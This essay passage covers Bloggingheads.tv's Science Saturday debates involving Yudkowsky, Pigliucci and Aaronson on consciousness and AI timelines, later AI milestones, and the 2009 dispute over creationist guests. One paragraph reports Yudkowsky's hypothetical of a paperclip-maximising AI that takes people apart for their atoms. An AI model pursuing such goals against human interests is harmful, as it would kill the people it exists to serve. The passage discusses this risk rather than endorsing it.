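The analogy may be right for consciousness. If experience depends on the particular chemistry of living brains, as sugar depends on carbon, a simulated brain might report that it sees red without seeing anything. But a good enough simulation would have experience if experience depends only on how information is processed. The analogy illustrates the first possibility without giving a reason to prefer it. A test of behaviour could not settle this version of Chalmers's hard problem, because the simulation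 would behave the same way in both cases.

Another viewer complained that the two men went in circles because Pigliucci kept moving between intelligence and consciousness. Yudkowsky could have conceded the point about consciousness without weakening his argument much, since an intelligence explosion requires only machines that are good at designing machines. The same concession would have hurt Kurzweil's position more, because anyone who hopes to live for ever as software needs the software to be conscious.

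Pigliucci was not persuaded. The following April he wrote *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* (Pigliucci, 2011), and in its full title he asked whether Kurzweil is a visionary genius or a "pseudoscientific crank". In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (Pigliucci, 2013), he called the singularity and related ideas "borderline pseudoscience", although he cheerfully noted that two of his collaborators were fans of Yudkowsky's website or involved with it.

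### Aaronson's thousand years

Yudkowsky's 2009 conversation with Aaronson was friendlier. They talked mostly about the singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised in case they had agreed too much.

The guests' main disagreement about AI was over timing. A viewer objected in the comments to Aaronson's estimate that computers would need more than 1,000 years to match human intelligence. He had given a similar answer the year before in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008), where he wrote that if forced at gunpoint to guess, he would expect "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

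One reason was his field, theoretical computer science, which is full of problems that researchers can state exactly but have no idea how to solve. This had taught him to look for an easier question first. Another was his work on AI as a student, when programming Cornell's robot football team taught him a great deal about making robots pass a ball but little about the nature of intelligence.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance for knowledge that the problem was hard. Astronomers know what it takes to make a star out of hydrogen, he argued, so they know there is no clever shortcut, but nobody had that kind of knowledge about AI. He added that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away.

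The example of flight is selective, because researchers in the 1950s and 1960s made the opposite mistake and thought human-level AI was close. But their failed predictions also support Yudkowsky's conclusion, which was only that nobody could predict well when AI would arrive. His argument justified wide uncertainty about the date but could not show that AI was coming soon.

Aaronson also doubted that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, because above a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other one, only faster or slower. He suggested that an AI might be more like a human who thinks ten thousand times faster, and that people could follow its history in extreme slow motion. However, the theorem he relied on ignores limits on memory and time, and an explanation that would take someone a million years to follow is incomprehensible in practice.

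The viewer who objected to the 1,000 years asked what people could do that computers were unlikely to do within the next 20 years. Another commenter, Stas, answered that people could find short arguments or proofs for hard problems.

### What later events settle

That 20-year period runs until 2029, and computers have already done it. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. That is enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote out full proofs in ordinary language, as contestants must. The olympiad's judges marked Google DeepMind's proofs and found most of them easy to follow. In this case, at least, people could follow the machine's reasoning, as Aaronson had expected in 2008.

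METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a broader range of work. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this time had reached about an hour, after doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The best models then almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but completed fewer than a tenth of those that took more than about four hours.

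These tasks are mostly software and have checkable answers, so they do not cover everything people can do. Even so, Aaronson's estimate of centuries or millennia was far too long. Yudkowsky warned that nobody could tell how far away AI was, and that view has held up much better. So has his aeroplane analogy, since developers built these models before anyone had deciphered the neural code. Their success does not refute Horgan's narrower claim that uploading a mind requires the code.

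Later events do not favor Yudkowsky on every point. He said Moore's law was useless for predicting AI, yet much of the progress came from training models with more and more computing power, and Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level AI no longer looks eccentric. METR's trend does not measure *k* either, because people, money and new chips all contribute to it, and an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the improvement comes from the AI itself.

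None of this affects Pigliucci's and Lanier's doubts about machine consciousness, because a proof is equally valid whether or not its author experienced anything while finding it.

An AI's capability does not settle whether it is dangerous either, though it makes the question more urgent. In the 2016 interview Horgan suggested superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realise that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky replied that an act can only be stupid relative to what someone wants, so an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would not be making a mistake if it took people apart for their atoms. He thought many different goals would give a powerful AI a use for matter and energy, and so a reason to do the same.

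This shows that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but not that developers will build an AI with such goals. Yudkowsky agreed that they could avoid doing so if they understood well enough how to choose an AI's goals. He also accepted that the methods they use to control weaker systems might work on stronger ones, in which case MIRI's work would have been unnecessary, but he thought this unlikely.

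Aaronson and Yudkowsky discussed the subject again in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a conversation about human extinction and how to make AI safe. Aaronson posted a transcript. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI.

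## Whom did the series reach, and how should it have chosen its guests?

No published viewing or download figures for Science Saturday have turned up, so the size of its audience is unknown. Most evidence of its reach comes from viewers who wrote comments about an episode.

After Yudkowsky's conversation with Lanier in November 2008, a first-time visitor to Yudkowsky's blog wrote that they had come "over from bloggingheads". They had expected to sympathise with Lanier but found his reasoning circular. One commenter told Yudkowsky to count them among his regular readers. Another viewer had found singularity enthusiasts off-putting, but became more sympathetic because Lanier could not defend his position. At least one viewer thought Yudkowsky had lost and worried that everyone else was siding with him.

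The conversation brought Yudkowsky at least one new reader and shifted a few attitudes. But the comments on his blog probably make him look more persuasive than he was, because viewers who disliked him had little reason to go there and say so. The viewer who warmed to AI did so because Lanier argued badly, which is better evidence about Lanier than about AI.

Yudkowsky later asked his readers whom he should talk to next. In *With whom shall I diavlog?* he wrote that Bloggingheads could not get the President of France but had "some street cred with mid-rank celebrities and academics". Readers suggested Aaronson, Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the economist Robin Hanson and Wright himself, among many others. One told Yudkowsky that he came across badly on video because he tended to ignore the substance of what the other person said. The post drew 163 comments,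 which is a lot for a blog, but the count is a poor guide to the number of viewers. A few people wrote many of the comments, and some of those recommending guests may rarely have watched the programme.

People were still using some of the conversations years later. In May 2013 MIRI published a transcript of the conversation with Aaronson, typed up by three volunteers. An earlier MIRI essay on when AI would be created had also referred to it. But MIRI was Yudkowsky's institute, so this is evidence of continued use among people who already cared about the subject. Showing that the series changed public opinion would have required a survey of the public, and apparently nobody did one.

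### The Nelson and Behe conversations

By 25 July 2009 the site had posted "Science Saturday: Inside the Mind of a Creationist". In it Ronald Numbers, a historian of science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and an agnostic, talked with Paul Nelson, who believes the Earth is only thousands of years old. Nelson was a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the main organisation promoting intelligent design.

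Critics disagreed about how well Numbers had done. Nelson criticised the biologist Jerry Coyne in the episode, and Coyne complained that day in *Faitheist t.v.* (2009), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, that Numbers had stood "idly by". Zimmer objected that Numbers never challenged Nelson about the age of the Earth. *Bloggingheads' business plan* (2009), on The Panda's Thumb, credited Numbers with a fair defence of the principle that scientists should look only for natural causes. Its only real reservation was that a conversation with so little science had been released as Science Saturday.

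Killoren, who ran the Science Saturday conversations, had arranged this one and defended it in a comment on Carroll's post at Preposterous Universe. He argued that it explored how Nelson thinks and the intellectual tradition he belongs to, and that an educated audience did not need to be told that creationism is "hooey". This defence depends on who was watching, which nobody had measured. Zimmer pointed out that, according to surveys, many Americans are young-Earth creationists. Killoren was not sure of his defence, and he agreed with the scientists to call the episode a "failed experiment". Zimmer could not work out what a success would have looked like, but he carried on after the site assured him that the episode would not be repeated.

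In late August the site posted the interview with Behe, a biochemist at Lehigh University. John McWhorter, a linguist, had proposed the conversation and conducted it. He opened by telling Behe that Behe's book *The Edge of Evolution* was "absolutely shattering", and according to *Bye to Bloggingheads* he then said he could not see how skunks had evolved. Razib Khan watched to the end and reported in *John McWhorter & Michael Behe bloggingheads.tv, 2* that McWhorter was an atheist and had not come to believe in intelligent design. McWhorter was intrigued by it, and seemed to lack the biology to see what was wrong.

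The site took the interview down the same day, with a notice that McWhorter regretted it, took full responsibility and had asked for its removal. Behe told Christianity Today, in *Boycotting Bloggingheads* (2009), that the removal sent a message that an interviewer like McWhorter "risks his career". In an earlier post, *John McWhorter & Michael Behe bloggingheads.tv*, Khan had doubted that the interview threatened McWhorter's career, because McWhorter's main support came from a conservative think tank and creationism is no disgrace among American conservatives. Khan suspected that horrified friends had emailed McWhorter, but he was guessing, as was Behe.

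Wright was on a silent meditation retreat at the time. He restored the interview when he came back, four days after his staff had removed it. In a note quoted by a Beliefnet columnist who supports intelligent design, Wright wrote that he could not justify the removal by any general principle he would want the site to follow.

### The departures

Christianity Today reported that Carroll and Zimmer left because Wright had put the interview back, but they gave a different reason in their own posts. Neither had wanted it removed. Carroll thought the removal fed the creationists' sense of persecution, and Zimmer called it a bad decision.

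Carroll and Zimmer left after a conference call with Wright and his staff on 31 August. Carroll had expected Wright to agree at once that viewers could count on both speakers being "non-crackpots", but came away believing Wright did not agree. Zimmer had expected to hear about some kind of editorial oversight, like that at the magazines and newspapers he wrote for.

Wright replied in the comments under Carroll's post that Carroll had left out some key points Wright made on the call. Zimmer denied that he or Carroll had misrepresented it. Wright said that the staff had arranged both conversations without his knowledge and that he would probably have approved neither. He had told them more than a year earlier that Behe should appear only with a real expert in the relevant biology, and had now told them to check with him first. Killoren added that he had set up the Nelson conversation without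 telling his colleague Sang Ngo, and that Ngo had set up the Behe interview without telling him. This makes a deliberate turn towards creationism unlikely, but it also suggests that the site was poorly supervised.

By 6 September the astronomer Phil Plait had left too, as Coyne noted in *Phil Plait no longer a Blogginghead* (2009). Plait complained in his own post, *Bloggingheads: Capo non grata*, that the site had featured creationists and "called that science". The criticism was fair of the Nelson episode, which had "Science" in its title, but not of the Behe interview, which was not a Science Saturday episode. PZ Myers also said he would not appear again.

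In *Sean Carroll and Carl Zimmer quit Bloggingheads for promoting creationism* (2009), Coyne asked the hosts, Horgan and Johnson, to resign as well unless Wright promised to stop. They stayed, and the series ran for two more years. Horgan, who rejects intelligent design, told Christianity Today, "As long as these ideas remain influential, we need to keep arguing about them."

### Rules for choosing guests

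Zimmer required everyone in a discussion about science to rely on peer-reviewed research that bears directly on the subject. Behe failed this test because he had made his case in popular books. The nearest thing he had to a supporting paper was five years old, presented a computer model and did not mention intelligent design. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch had rebutted it, and hardly anyone had cited it since.

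Carroll asked instead whether the speakers were serious people on the subject. He would have accepted Behe on another topic, or a historian discussing intelligent design as a social movement. But he would not have accepted Behe discussing the scientific merits of intelligent design, even opposite an expert biologist, because biologists do not argue about whether a designer interferes with evolution.

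Wright compared his site to a television network, arguing that nobody refuses to appear on a network merely because it once interviewed a creationist. Carroll thought it was more like a single programme, where each episode affects the reputation of the others. The Panda's Thumb argued similarly that scientists lend a site their credibility when they appear on it, and that Bloggingheads had used up that credibility on creationists. Carroll's comparison is the better one for Science Saturday, which had its own name and regular hosts, but it suits the rest of the site less well. One of Carroll's commenters remarked that plenty of the site's political guests were not worth listening to either.

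Wright would not promise to ban creationists. He could imagine questioning them about their religious motives, or pairing Behe with Richard Dawkins, who knows the biology and can explain it. The site then published an editorial policy, promising conversations on issues "on which reasonable people have a diversity of viewpoints". It would choose people for their past contributions to public debate, without necessarily seeing merit in their views. A commenter on the website Less Wrong found this disappointingly vague, and the policy does not define who counts as reasonable. Wright's earlier instruction to his staff about Behe was more useful because in it he specified whom to pair him with. But he admitted that most such pairings would be too technical for ordinary viewers to follow.

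Yudkowsky (2009) announced on 7 September, in *Why I'm Staying On Bloggingheads.tv*, that he would keep appearing. Wright had called the episode foolish and apologised, and Yudkowsky thought people deserved another chance after an honest mistake. He also saw no hidden religious agenda. The site had let him argue with Adam Frank, an atheist who thought scientific wonder had much in common with the roots of religion, and nobody had complained that Yudkowsky was too hostile to religion. He warned that if everyone who thought science and religion incompatible left, only people who thought them compatible would remain. He thought Wright might dislike Behe too, but did not have to punish him in exactly the way the critics wanted.

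In the comments he said that creationists should get some space for debate, since they already had plenty of airtime and listeners. If eminent scientists feared lending them prestige, he suggested, the site could send a bright teaching assistant in jeans. A reader named Kevin answered that creationists want debates because a debate makes it look as if there is something to discuss. Sending an assistant might weaken that impression, but the site would still have to find one who could beat an experienced speaker.

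Hanson disliked boycotts altogether. He wrote that a view with a 90% chance of being wrong has a 10% chance of being right, and that everyone loses if its advocates cannot make their best case. The argument is good for a view with a 10% chance, but the chance that the Earth is young is far smaller, and the hour given to Nelson could have gone to another guest. Zimmer made this complaint when he asked why the site would bother with Nelson "when the world of credible and interesting science is so wide". Carroll and Zimmer also didn't silence anyone, because both conversations stayed online. Hanson's worry applies more to what might have followed if editors had learned to avoid any guest who might drive the scientists away.

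Another commenter, Wei Dai, defended the people who left. He argued that physics journals do not print every crank, and that physicists would stop contributing to one that did. He added that society rewards scientists partly with status, so it is reasonable for them not to want theirs diluted. He accepted that people who exclude cranks will sometimes exclude someone who was right, but saw no sign that Carroll and the others had set their standards too high. A third reader, wedrifid, replied that most of the lost learning comes from never inviting the advocates of unfashionable ideas, rather than from dramatic boycotts.

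### Ageing, AI and the same rules

Yudkowsky had himself conducted a friendly interview with Aubrey de Grey of the Methuselah Foundation, at Bloggingheads' request. De Grey wants to reverse ageing by repairing the damage that builds up in the body's cells and molecules, and his ideas were far from the scientific consensus. Yudkowsky told his readers that the two already agreed about most things and that de Grey did most of the talking.

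De Grey gave a 50% chance that medicine capable of getting people to the age of 200 would arrive between 2030 and 2040, in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey Versus David Brin on Engineered Longevity* (2010). Fight Aging! supports his approach but acknowledged that other researchers hoped only to slow ageing and expected little progress for decades.

Christian Szegedy, a commenter on Less Wrong, asked whether the objection to the Behe interview also applied to Yudkowsky's interview with de Grey. Yudkowsky answered that the site had requested an interview, not a debate, and that he had questioned de Grey in one or two places where they disagreed. That description would nearly fit McWhorter's interview with Behe as well. In both cases an admirer from another field interviewed someone with a disputed theory of biology. Wright's rule about expert opponents would have required a biologist for both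 de Grey and Behe.

De Grey fares better under Zimmer's rule. According to Fight Aging!'s *Point of Inquiry Interview With Aubrey de Grey* (2008), he had published extensively on ageing and edited a peer-reviewed journal, *Rejuvenation Research*. His publications support a discussion of how cells accumulate damage, but they do not establish his dates for 200-year lives as a scientific finding. An interviewer who knew the field could have pressed him on that difference.

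That rule is harder to apply to the singularity. In 2009 there was little peer-reviewed research on when machines would match people, so a strict editor would have had to turn away both Yudkowsky and Horgan's attacks on him. String theorists would have qualified easily because they had published many papers, although nobody could test the theory. Requiring peer review is reasonable for people who report what scientists have found, but it helps much less in choosing people to argue about what engineers will build.

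A commenter on Aaronson's blog asked why creationists had outraged the site's contributors but singularity guests had not, even though Horgan had called the singularity movement a cult. The commenter found it hard to take the singularity seriously, especially its urgency, given the state of AI at the time.

The two cases differ in their evidence. Nelson's belief in a young Earth contradicts many independent measurements by geologists and physicists. Behe accepted an old Earth and common descent, as Myers pointed out under Carroll's post, but claimed that features needing two or more mutations were next to impossible without a designer. Myers replied that geneticists see such events all the time. Nobody in 2009 had comparable evidence that human-level AI was impossible, far away or close. Aaronson expected it to take many centuries, but told his readers that he considered these questions important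 and the singularity's claims less settled than evolution.

The singularity therefore passes Carroll's test, because informed people disagreed about it. Passing does not excuse overconfidence, though. Another of Aaronson's commenters thought Yudkowsky sounded very sure of himself for someone discussing things nobody had ever seen, a fair complaint about any firm forecast of AI at the time. The remedy was to pair him with a sceptic, as the series usually did. Horgan, Lanier, Pigliucci and Aaronson all disagreed with him on camera, which may be another reason nobody resigned. An editor who had excluded the subject as crankery would have made the kind of mistake that Wei Dai accepted as a consequence of having standards.

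### Wright's later conversations about AI

Wright has since made AI a regular subject of his own programme, Nonzero. As of 22 January 2026, Bloggingheads.tv listed "AI After Us", in which he and the podcaster Daniel Faggella discussed what might happen to humankind as AI grows more powerful, including whether AI might succeed us. It also listed "AI Consciousness: The Hard Problem", in which he and the AI researcher Cameron Berg discussed whether AI systems are or might become sentient, and what could be learned about this from Berg's experiments on language models.

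The format is much the same as in 2007, with two people talking at length about a question neither can settle. In *20 Years Ago, Bloggingheads Was a Trailblazer* (Wright, 2025), Wright and Aryeh Cohen-Wade, who used to work for the site, discussed how it had anticipated later trends in online media. They may be right about the format, though neither is a neutral judge. Wright's choice to cover AI is not evidence that Science Saturday was influential, because by 2026 he had good reason to cover it even if Horgan and Yudkowsky had never argued about it on his site.
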